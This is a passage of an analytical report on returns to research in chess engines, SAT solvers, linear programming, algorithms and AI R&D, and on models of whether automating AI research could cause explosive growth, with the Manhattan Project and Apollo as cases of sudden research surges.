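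Explosive growth requires considerably less automation when all these feedback loops are combined. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough, and that automating 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate. Hardware has had unusually high returns, so automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

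The 13% figure assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. If the remaining human tasks are harder to replace than this, they limit output as AI labour becomes abundant. In a simulation by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, described in the Princeton webinar series Markus' Academy, such tasks delay explosive growth by about 75 years. In Davidson and colleagues' model, fast enough automation offsets this effect.

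Davidson and colleagues note that if feedback is only slightly above the threshold, output could still take many decades to become infinite. The time also depends heavily on the initial growth rate. With an exponent of 1.1, software that initially doubles every month reaches infinity in about 14 months, while an economy that initially grows at 3% a year takes about 330 years.

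## Whether returns fell over decades of work on chess, SAT solving and linear programming

People have worked on chess programs, SAT solvers and linear programming for much longer than on modern AI, so these fields better show how returns change as a field matures. Returns did not decline smoothly in any of the three. Large gains came in bursts separated by slower periods, one of which lasted about a decade. Central estimates of r range from 0.83 for chess to 3.5 for SAT solving, and all depend heavily on how researchers measured progress.

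### Chess

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers develop together. Its developers measure its strength in Elo points, a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%. To convert Elo points into software efficiency, Erdil and colleagues used the Stockfish project's own measurements of how much stronger the program gets when it has more time to think:

gain in software efficiency = e^(Elo gain / 143)

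Doubling the thinking time adds about 99 points, so a new version that is 99 points stronger on the same computer counts as twice as efficient.

The estimate of r for Stockfish uses the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, as the measure of research input. When developers have an idea for improving Stockfish, Fishtest plays the changed version against the current one many times, so the number of tests shows roughly how many ideas people tried. Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many games. If tests became longer as Stockfish improved, the test count misses some of the growth in effort, and the estimate of r is too high.

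Between 2013 and 2024, the number of Stockfish tests grew by 23% a year and the engine's software efficiency by 55%, a ratio of 2.4. The full statistical fit, which uses 255 dated ratings, gives a much lower r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15) and treats much of the progress as temporary. At that r, if tests kept growing by 23% a year, efficiency would eventually grow by only 19% a year, so Stockfish's progress could slow greatly without any fall in r.

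An r of 0.83 is slightly more than one standard error below 1, so the data don't rule out a value above 1. The fitted exponents are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. In a feedback loop with these values, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last, and the eleventh would take about 80% longer than the first.

Chess is also the only one of these fields where the data separate λ from β reasonably well, because test counts and efficiency did not rise in step. With a λ of 0.39, a 900-fold surge in research would make progress 14 times faster, compared with 59 times for a λ of 0.6. But Stockfish has never had a surge close to that size. Its λ also describes growth in both ideas and the computing power to test them, so extra ideas alone would probably achieve less.

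The largest single gain came in 2020, when developers added a small neural network (NNUE) to evaluate positions. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the number of ideas and code changes then rose considerably, so some of the effort followed the breakthrough. Erdil and colleagues found statistically significant evidence that testing speeds up progress (p = 0.004), whereas the equivalent test on American productivity gave p = 0.13. But their fitted model predicted the last fifth of the data only slightly better than a model in which testing had no effect.

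The estimate uses a single r for the whole period, so it can't show whether returns changed after 2020. Later releases give some indication. Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 points over version 15, and versions 17 and 18 each gained up to 46 over the version before. Version 17 came out in September 2024 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20240906-1453*, 2024), and the release build of version 18 is dated January 2026 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146*, 2026). By the formula above, 46 points in 17 months is an efficiency gain of about 26% a year, roughly half the earlier average. If testing kept growing at its old rate, this is close to what the fitted equation predicts with a constant r.

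The Stockfish team also reports that version 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality. Under the formula, a sixfold gain equals 256 Elo points, but versions 16 and 17 together gained at most 96. Version 15 would have had to gain at least 160, more than three times as much as either of its successors. It is more likely that each point now represents a larger gain in speed than it used to, because very strong programs draw more of their games. Version 14 came out in July 2021, so a sixfold gain by September 2024 means about 76% a year. Measured by speed, then, progress has not slowed, although the Elo figures suggest that it has.

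Progress was uneven between releases too. In a forum thread started by Jouni (2025), *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, a user pointed out that the lead over version 17 had recently grown from about 32 points to 45. The user described this as a month of truly impressive gains, which made up more than a quarter of the lead.

Test counts also leave out some of the work behind recent gains. Version 18 uses a redesigned network, and its developers can now train networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a separate chess program. If such outside help grew faster than the number of tests, r is lower than an estimate based on test counts.

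### SAT solving

A SAT problem is a logical formula made up of statements that can each be true or false. A SAT solver tries to find a combination of true and false values that makes the whole formula true, or to prove that none exists. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking computer chip designs.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared two decades of progress in software and hardware. They ran three old solvers, from 1996 to 2003, on a computer from 2019, and three new ones, from 2016 to 2019, on a computer from 1999. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. They also ran both groups on computers of their own era. The average numbers of problems solved were:

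| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new computer. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers solved it, both combinations solved 124 problems. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, but warn that other problems or solvers might give a different result.

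Better software also helped more on better hardware. The new solvers solved 41 more problems than the old ones on the 1999 computer, but 111 more on the 2019 computer. MapleSat19 solved the most problems on the 2019 computer, 195, but only 77 on the 1999 one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware. Much software progress may therefore have depended on better hardware, which supports adjusting r downward for a feedback loop on fixed hardware.

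They tested several solvers from the years in between as well, which gives a rough timeline:

| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| MiniSat | 2008 | 84 | 178 |
| Lingeling | 2013 | 87 | 186 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

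On the new computer, most of the improvement came between 2003 and 2008. Later solvers could add little because MiniSat had left only 22 problems unsolved. The old computer left more room for improvement, yet the most problems solved on it rose only from 84 in 2008 to 106 in 2016, and neither 2019 solver beat that. This looks like a slowdown, but solvers designed for modern machines are at a disadvantage on old ones. The number of problems solved is also a poor measure of efficiency, since solving the hardest ones may take a far more than proportional gain in speed.

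Erdil and colleagues estimate an r of 3.54 for SAT solving, with a 90% interval from 1.28 to 6.90. It is the highest estimate in their study and the only one whose interval excludes 1. But they guessed the growth rate behind it indirectly. The time leap challenge concluded that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, but did not measure how fast SAT software improved. Erdil and colleagues assumed that hardware efficiency doubled every two years and gave SAT software the same doubling time. Their SAT estimate therefore deserves much less weight than the one for chess.

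### Linear and mixed-integer programming

Linear programming finds the best plan when the goal and all the limits are simple sums, as when an oil refinery decides how much of each fuel to make. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on a route, which makes the problems much harder. Companies have paid for faster solvers for decades, so there are long records of solver speed.

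Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran solvers from about 2001 and about 2020 on the same modern computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. To isolate the effect of hardware, they also ran unchanged old software on an old and a new machine. The average gains were:

| | Algorithms | Hardware | Both |
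|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 9-fold | 20-fold | 180-fold |
| Mixed-integer programming | 50-fold | 20-fold | 1,000-fold |

The algorithm figures, including the 50-fold one, cover only problems that both generations of solvers could solve within a day, so they leave out progress on harder problems. In one standard collection of 240 mixed-integer problems, 149 were too hard for every old solver, even on the modern computer, but the new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on them. However, developers have tuned their solvers on these well-known collections, which may exaggerate the gains.

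Erdil and colleagues estimated r for linear programming from the ninefold gain, which equals one doubling about every 6.3 years. They got 1.08, with a 90% interval from 0.25 to 3.10. They do not give a separate estimate for mixed-integer programming. If its research input grew as fast as linear programming's, dividing the solvers' rate of improvement by the growth rate of research input would give an r of about 2.7. The same simple method gives 1.5 for linear programming.

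An average over 20 years hides large changes in the pace of improvement. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, recalls that by the 1980s hardly anyone expected linear programming software to get much better. The standard method, the simplex algorithm, was nearly 40 years old. In 1984, however, Narendra Karmarkar published a practical alternative, which led to a new family of methods and renewed interest in improving the simplex algorithm. Between 1988 and 2004, better algorithms made one leading solver about 3,300 times faster, and better machines contributed another factor of 1,600.

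Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, reports no significant algorithmic improvement between 2004 and about 2015, followed by a roughly threefold gain for simplex methods on large problems over the next seven years. The table shows what these figures would imply for r if the number of researchers had grown by 7.3% a year throughout, the rate implied by Erdil and colleagues' estimate. The illustration is rough because the periods overlap and the gains come from different sets of problems.

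| Period | Gain from algorithms | Growth a year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2004 | 3,300-fold | 66% | 7.0 |
| 2004 to about 2015 | None that was significant | About 0 | About 0 |
| About 2015 to 2022 | 3-fold on large problems | 17% | 2.2 |
| 2001–2020, from Koch and colleagues | 9-fold | 12% | 1.5 |

Neither a constant r nor a steadily declining one fits this history well. Extrapolating the 1988–2004 pace for another 11 years would have predicted a further gain of about 260-fold, almost none of which happened. But the 3,300-fold gain from 1988 to 2004 itself followed years of little progress, so a decade-long pause is weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit.

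The pause after 2004 may also be due to a lack of effort. Most practitioners considered linear programming a solved problem, and solver companies had more to gain from mixed-integer programming. The solver company Gurobi (2017) reported that slow linear programming held up only about 2% of mixed-integer problems. If developers had moved to other work, progress could have stopped without any fall in returns. Counts of academic authors would not show this shift, because much of the work takes place inside companies.

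Progress in mixed-integer programming was steadier but also slowed down. Koch and colleagues summarise earlier studies of CPLEX, a commercial solver:

| Versions compared | Number of problems | Average gain | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 and 2007 | 1,734 | 68-fold | 30% |
| 1997 and 2002 | 758 | 12-fold | 64% |
| 2002 and 2012 | 2,928 | 4.7-fold | 17% |

The pace of progress fell by about two thirds on a logarithmic scale after 2002, but it does not seem to have kept falling. Koch and colleagues reported a 50-fold gain between 2001 and 2020, which works out at 22% a year. If CPLEX was typical of the best solvers until 2012, progress after that must have been faster than 22% a year.

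These growth rates depend heavily on which problems researchers choose. For problems that took the 1997 version of CPLEX more than 27 hours, the 2002 version was 528 times faster instead of 12. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that mixed-integer solvers became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, not counting hardware. If this and the 68-fold gain to 2007 measured the same thing, solvers would have become about 11,500 times faster between 2007 and 2015, which is hard to believe given the CPLEX results up to 2012. Koch and colleagues show how easily such differences can arise. Their data give a 37-fold gain for one collection with a time limit of one hour, but more than 8,000-fold with a limit of 24 hours and a heavy penalty for unsolved problems.

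*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes 21 years of steady gains in linear programming that outpaced improvements in computer chips. It also warns that the chief executive of Gurobi, who had an incentive to show large gains, designed the benchmark and did the analysis. The progress looked smooth partly because the benchmark averages many problems of varying difficulty.

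Koch and colleagues see signs of diminishing returns, as each new idea tends to help a smaller share of problems than the last, but every release still brings significant improvements. In 2020, they knew of no leading solver that used graphics chips. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists the growing use of these chips in linear programming as a source of continuing progress. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* reports that solvers launched by Chinese companies since 2019 already rank among the best on standard benchmarks.

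### Algorithms that stopped improving

Chess, SAT solving and linear programming have good records partly because people cared enough to keep improving them, so they are probably more successful than the average field. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covers a much broader group. It uses 57 textbooks to identify 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem exactly, and traces every improvement in how the number of steps grows with problem size.

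About half of the algorithm families barely improved, but 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone found an algorithm whose number of steps didn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Progress was fastest in the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the families known at the time, and it slowed in later decades.

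Sherry and Thompson are not sure why progress slowed. The easy ideas may have run out, or researchers may have turned to approximate methods. Some algorithms had also reached a proven optimum. Sorting a list by comparing two items at a time is one example. Each comparison has only two possible outcomes, so it can at best halve the number of orders the list might be in. Any method therefore needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case to sort a million items. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, never needs more than about 19 million. Further research could save at most about 3% of the comparisons, so r for this problem is effectively zero.

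An algorithm family can also reach its best known form very quickly. Finding the most efficient search tree for a set of data originally took a number of steps that grew exponentially with the size of the set. In 1971, one improvement made the problem manageable and a second made it fast, and nobody has found an exact method with better scaling since. An estimate of r made in 1972 would have been enormous and would have been no guide to the next 50 years.

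Forethought's figure of about 4 for algorithms in general comes from this study's results for problems with a billion items. The median family improved by 15% a year on problems with a million items, which would lower r to about 2, and by 6% a year on problems with a thousand, which would lower it to about 0.9. Large problems may be the better comparison for AI, which uses huge amounts of data, but the choice of problem size alone can determine whether r is above or below 1.

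### How far these records apply to AI

Returns have been much lower in the economy as a whole than in software. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 0.32 from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), and its own reanalysis of the data gives about 0.25. If AI software came to resemble the average technology, as Davidson and Houlden think it may, a feedback loop would slow sharply. But Bloom and colleagues could include individual fields only where they could match research to results. They had to leave out the falling price of light, for example, because it depended on too many kinds of research, from electric generators to LEDs. Their estimate for the whole economy avoids that problem, but it combines young industries with very old ones, so it does not show how returns changed within any of them.

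Research input grew much more slowly in all of these fields than it has in AI. The estimates imply that the number of authors rose by about 8% a year for SAT solving and 7% for linear programming, or roughly four- to sixfold over two decades. The leading AI laboratories increase their staff by that much in about two years. The long records therefore give some idea of how returns change as software improves, but research input never rose sharply enough to show how much effort a field can use productively at once.

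The cause of the bursts also matters for feedback loops. If a slow period ends when someone finds a new idea, a much larger research workforce could shorten it from a decade to months. If it ends because better hardware makes new methods practical, more researchers would help much less. Linear programming has examples of both. Karmarkar's breakthrough was mathematical, while Bixby describes how more powerful computers in the 1970s let programmers try ideas that would have been unworkable on earlier machines.

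Each of these fields works on a fixed problem, which may bring its limit closer. No chess program can do better than perfect play, and no sorting method can beat the proven minimum. AI developers can look for gains across many tasks, including ones that no AI can yet do, much as the new mixed-integer solvers made whole classes of problems solvable. This is a reason to expect returns in AI to last longer. But most estimates of r for AI also measure gains at a fixed level of performance, and those gains could run out while AI continues to improve in other ways.

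## How a changing mix of research work changes overall returns

Work on a chess program addresses one problem, but AI research includes designing architectures, collecting data, improving models after pre-training, writing engineering code and choosing which experiments to run. An estimate of r for AI software averages over these activities, so it can change when effort shifts between them, even if returns within each activity stay the same.

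### How hiring changes the average

Suppose that software gains come from pre-training and post-training, and that the two gains multiply together. Overall returns are then:

r = r(pre) × n(pre) + r(post) × n(post)

Here n is the number of times effort on an activity doubles for each doubling of total effort. For example, if r is 0.5 for pre-training and 0.7 for post-training, and both teams grow at the same rate, overall r is 1.2.

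Now suppose that a laboratory has 80 people on pre-training and 20 on post-training, and assigns every new recruit to post-training:

| Total staff | Pre-training staff | Post-training staff | Overall r |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 100 to 200 | 80 | From 20 to 120 | 1.81 |
| From 200 to 400 | 80 | From 120 to 320 | 0.99 |
| From 400 to 800 | 80 | From 320 to 720 | 0.82 |
| Much larger | 80 | Nearly everyone | 0.70 |

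Estimating r from the first doubling would imply an explosion, while estimating it from the third would imply a slowdown, even though ideas in each activity got harder to find at the same rate throughout. The first estimate is high only because post-training started with so few people that its staff could grow sixfold while the laboratory as a whole doubled in size.

### A thousandfold speed-up in half of the work

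Automation could change the mix of research work much faster than hiring does, and it is uneven across tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models.

A laboratory's researchers might spend half their time writing code and half choosing experiments. If AI then produces a thousand times as much code but can't help choose experiments, the effect on research input depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two activities, and on whether the people who used to write code start choosing experiments instead.

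| Elasticity of substitution | Research input if nobody moves | Research input if the coders move |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 500 times | 501 times |
| 2 | 266 times | 273 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 45 times |
| 0.61 | 2.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0 (perfect complements) | No change | 2 times |

Plentiful code can partly replace good judgement, because a laboratory can implement many more ideas and test which ones work. But each test uses computing power, so coding and judgement are more likely to be complements if hardware is fixed.

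The speed-up also changes how much further progress raises research input. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, doubling the amount of code raises research input by 36% at the start, but by less than 1% after the thousandfold increase. If the activities are perfect substitutes, a doubling raises research input by 50% at the start and by almost 100% after the increase. An exponent fitted before automation would therefore be too high afterwards if the activities are complements and too low if they are substitutes.

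The slower activity may speed up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli built a model of AI research in October 2026 to address this problem. Jones's equation adds all research effort into one number, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Taken literally, the equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into many tasks that are complements.

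AI can then improve in two ways. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. These definitions differ from ordinary usage, since an AI that starts writing better code at the same cost has become more efficient, not more capable. Both depend on the level of AI technology, A:

share of tasks that only humans can do = A^(−μ)

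AI output per unit of computing power ∝ A^η

The exponents μ (mu) and η (eta) measure how strongly each responds to better technology. The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. The laboratory divides both across tasks to get the most research done, so people usually work only on those AI can't do.

The table applies Tadepalli's formula with an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks. It gives research input as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone.

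| AI labour compared with human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| 1 million times | 5.9 | 364 | About 92,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, making it 100,000 times more efficient raises research input from 4.3 to just 5.9, because the tasks left to humans limit the total. Economists call this a Baumol effect. But if AI labour stays at ten times human labour, research input can't exceed 11, the total supply of labour, however many tasks AI learns, because greater capability only spreads the same AI labour across more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of automated researchers.

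Sustained acceleration therefore requires two separate returns to be above 1:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Efficiency returns are the usual r, applied to the amount of AI labour. Human-only tasks put a ceiling on research input, and capability returns are the number of times that ceiling doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. With the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.61, halving the share of human-only tasks raises the ceiling about sixfold.

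At any moment, how strongly research input responds to better technology is roughly a weighted average of the two effects. As technology improves, the weaker effect gets more weight, and it eventually determines whether progress accelerates. Past data could therefore show strong overall returns even if the weaker effect was too weak to sustain an explosion.

### The calibration

Tadepalli's r of 1.07, with its interval of 0.45 to 2.52, measures efficiency returns. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli estimates its growth from METR's time horizon at 50% reliability. The calculation has four steps:

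1. The time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year.
2. Better software accounts for about 46% of this growth, and more computing power for the rest.
3. Longer tasks make up a shrinking share of research hours. The share in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), with k = 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.
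4. Dividing by the growth rate of laboratory staff and by 1 − σ gives the returns:

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86), or 3.45 before rounding the inputs

The 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The median in the simulations is only 2.01, because Tadepalli's ranges for k and σ extend further below the baseline values than above them.

Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the 200,000 simulations. Only the capability return does in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The simulations also draw capability and efficiency growth independently. If the same discoveries tend to improve both, both returns would exceed 1 more often, but in at most 56% of simulations, the share in which the efficiency return exceeds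 1.

Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of simulations, and its growth rate is the largest source of uncertainty. Tadepalli therefore suggests that governments wanting to prevent an explosion should focus on efficiency. Lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough at the baseline, but it would take a cut of about 60% at the top of the interval.

The model leaves out the computing power that laboratories need for experiments, so it can't test the argument that fixed hardware would make the gains fade early. If an AI has better research judgement than any human, the model treats it only as more efficient at that task.

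### Extrapolating to longer tasks

The model extrapolates two exponents, μ and η, instead of one. It assumes that both stay constant however advanced AI becomes, and an explosion is defined by what happens as A grows without limit. An efficiency return of 1.07 measured today can't show that η will stay the same after another millionfold gain.

The assumption about task length also goes well beyond the data. Tadepalli starts with 96 tasks that METR has timed people doing, but only 15 of them took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Of the 31 tasks in METR's full set that should take at least eight hours, only five have measured times.

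If task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, k should be about the same wherever the fit starts. In both of the datasets that Tadepalli fits this way, it rises steeply:

| Shortest task in the fit | METR's tasks | k | Issues from open-source projects | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 148 | 0.86 |
| 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 68 | 1.25 |
| 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 21 | 1.87 |

The rise could mean that long tasks really do become rare quickly, which would make capability returns higher than the baseline. But long tasks could also look rare because METR left them out when collecting the data. Some of its tasks had an eight-hour limit, and it asked the open-source developers for issues that would take at most two hours.

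If k is 0.52 instead of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 30% of the remaining human work instead of 60%, and capability returns fall to 1.37. Tadepalli could find no direct estimate of σ and took 0.61 from a model of the whole economy. Setting σ to zero with k at 1.31 gives capability returns of 1.35. Either change alone leaves capability returns above 1, but together they lower them to 0.53.

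The choice of k matters more for work that takes weeks or months. Tasks longer than four hours account for about 74% of the hours in METR's measured tasks. Extending the tail from there puts under 4% of research hours in tasks longer than a 40-hour week if k is 1.31, and about 22% if k is 0.52. Developing a new training method can take months, and METR's tasks are poor evidence about such projects because the tasks are scored automatically, have a clearly defined scope and need little outside context.

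The simulations vary k but always assume the Pareto shape. If 5% of research tasks stayed beyond AI no matter how long its time horizon became, capability returns would eventually fall to zero, and no explosion could sustain itself. But with σ at 0.61, research input could still rise about 2,200-fold before reaching its ceiling, so failing Tadepalli's test doesn't rule out a very large temporary acceleration. If AI instead takes over every task, the capability condition no longer applies and only efficiency matters.

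New measurements may not settle the question soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Agents that can reach only the low apples

In Tadepalli's model, research needs the same tasks over and over, so a task that AI has learned keeps being useful. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, instead treat improvements as apples on a tree, which researchers can pick only once. People can eventually reach every apple. Agents pick faster for the same money, but only up to a certain height:

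share of apples left = h × e^(−a·x − b·y) + (1 − h) × e^(−b·y)

The agents can reach a share h of the apples. Spending is x on agents and y on people, and a and b measure how many apples agents and people, respectively, find for a given amount of spending.

Suppose that agents can reach 30% of the apples and pick ten times as fast as people for the same cost. A laboratory should use only agents at first, then switch to people once the agents have picked about 74% of what they can reach. By then the agents have picked 22% of all the apples, for a little over half of what it would have cost to have people pick them. Spending more on agents could never raise that share above 30%.

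Progress therefore jumps with each new generation of agents, then returns to the human pace. Jones's equation with AI researchers would instead predict a lasting acceleration. When Cunningham and Shetty translate their model into that equation, the exponent on human effort stays constant, but the exponent on agent effort falls as agents use up the apples within reach. An r fitted to decades of human research would then be wrong for agents, even if returns to human research never changed.

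For the same reason, adding up agents' work is misleading. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that agents in March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a week of professional work, and in another by about a month's worth. Running the agents again would not produce the same gain.

The evidence comes mostly from programming. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that improved the result, which together made training about 11% faster. In a public contest to train a similar model as quickly as possible, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, the Muon optimiser, cut the time by 21%, while two improvements from AI systems cut it by about 1% each.

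These comparisons don't show how far later agents can reach. They also favour humans, because people had already found many of the easy improvements before the agents arrived, and because they compare the contest's best human ideas with typical AI ones. In the model, agents could still start a self-sustaining loop if each generation finds enough improvements to extend the next one's reach by more than its own was extended. This depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the current reach, which can't be inferred from past human progress.

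### Rating 378 kinds of research work

Data on what researchers do would be a better guide than time horizons. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright took a step towards this in September 2026 with Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Tadepalli, they divided Anthropic's model research into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it.

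Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). AI that leads makes more of the consequential decisions, such as where to take the research next, than AI that "collaborates" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

If AI could do the 26% of tasks it leads without human help, Tadepalli's formula with σ at 0.61 implies that even unlimited AI labour would raise research input at most about 2.2-fold. This figure is rough because people may still do essential parts of the work that AI leads, and AI may be able to do other work that people haven't yet handed over.

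Anthropic's 26% figure is also a check on the use of time horizons. It matches a horizon of about four hours, because tasks of four hours or less make up 26% of the hours in METR's measured tasks. But Naam reports a benchmark horizon of nearly 27 hours, which would mean an automated share of about 94% under Tadepalli's baseline. Capability returns depend on how fast the horizon grows, not on its level, so a constant gap between benchmarks and real work would not change them. If the gap is widening, the estimated returns would be too high.

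Weighting by staff time creates its own composition effect. Suppose coding takes half of all staff time and AI takes it over completely. The researchers move to other work, and by the next survey almost nobody spends time on coding. Automation measured with the new weights would fall from 50% to nearly zero, even though AI does as much as before. Keeping the weights from an earlier year would avoid this.

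Favaro and Wright published only totals, not the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether AI leads a quarter of the work in every area or nearly all of the work in a few areas. If tasks are complements, the speed-up would be much smaller in the second case.

### From pre-training to post-training

For years, developers put most of their training effort into pre-training and treated post-training as a short finishing stage. This changed with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which depend heavily on post-training. Post-training now takes a much larger share of staff and computing power, though developers rarely publish the split.

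A shift of staff away from pre-training can make an exponent fitted on pre-training too low, because the efficiency data cover only pre-training while the staff figures cover the whole laboratory. Tadepalli's data on language model pre-training give an r of 1.15 when all laboratory staff are counted. If the share of staff working on pre-training had fallen from 80% to 40% over three years, the pre-training staff would have grown at a rate of 0.63 a year, and r for pre-training would be about 1.6. This calculation is only illustrative, since the efficiency and staff data cover different periods.

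Adding gains from post-training would raise overall r further, but an estimate made during the shift could be too high for later years. As in the hiring example, a small activity can grow much faster than the whole laboratory at first, but it can't keep doing so once most of the staff work on it.

Some of the fall in running costs also comes from spending more on training. Developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one, or train it on far more data than would normally be worthwhile. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more computing power for training can make a model about ten times cheaper to run. On fixed hardware, a laboratory could do this only by taking computing power from other work.

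AI agents may push the mix further towards post-training. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that agents will find pre-training hard to improve, because learning whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. Better prompts and scaffolding are much cheaper to test. They call their diagrams of this "very heuristic", but the diagrams give a reason to expect rapid early gains from automation even if pre-training later becomes the bottleneck.

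## What happened when research effort suddenly surged: the Manhattan Project and Apollo

The AI data contain no large, sudden jump in research effort, but spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo rose enormously within a few years. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and Apollo landed people on the Moon in 1969. Both are still poor tests of λ, because much of the money paid for factories and rockets rather than research, and nobody knows how long the work would have taken without the surge.

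### Spending, staff and time to the goal

In 2009, Deborah Stine compared the costs of the two projects in the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The table adds peak staff. The Manhattan Project figure comes from Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and the Apollo figure is the usual estimate, which includes contractors.

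| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost at the time | $2.2 billion (1942–46) | $19.4 billion (1960–73) |
| Total in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Average per year in 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Peak year at the time | About $0.9 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
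| Peak staff | About 130,000 | About 400,000 |
| Time from approval to goal | 2 years 7 months | About 8 years |

The peak year for spending on the bomb is uncertain. Stine gives 1946, but Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944, and the monthly records shown in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* also peak around then. Federal spending in 1944 was about $91 billion, so 1% of that was roughly $0.9 billion.

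How long the Manhattan Project took to test a bomb depends on the starting date. President Roosevelt gave final approval for a bomb in December 1942, and the first test came in July 1945. But he had approved uranium research in October 1939, according to the Department of Energy (2010), and counting from then more than doubles the time to nearly six years.

Both projects grew very quickly. Spending on fission research rose a few thousandfold in about three years, from only a few hundred thousand dollars in 1941. Apollo's budget rose roughly 19-fold, from about $160 million in 1962 to $3.0 billion in 1966. The 1962 budget understates how much work Apollo could build on, because the armed forces had already spent heavily on missiles.

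Planners underestimated how much effort the bomb would take. Their first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The project cost 15 times as much and finished after 1944.

### How the money bought speed

In May 1942, scientists had five possible ways to make the material for a bomb. Three separated the rare, useful form of uranium from ordinary uranium, and two turned uranium into plutonium in a reactor. The leaders of the research proposed pilot plants for all five before anyone had shown that any would work at scale (Gross and Sampat 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*). A year later they had dropped one, and they soon dropped another, leaving gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and graphite reactors.

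Suppose, for example, each route takes three years to try and has a 50% chance of working. Trying them one after another takes about six years on average, while trying five at once takes about three. Five times the effort roughly doubles the pace, which implies a λ of about 0.4. Going from five routes to fifty would save only about five more weeks, so λ would be close to zero beyond five routes.

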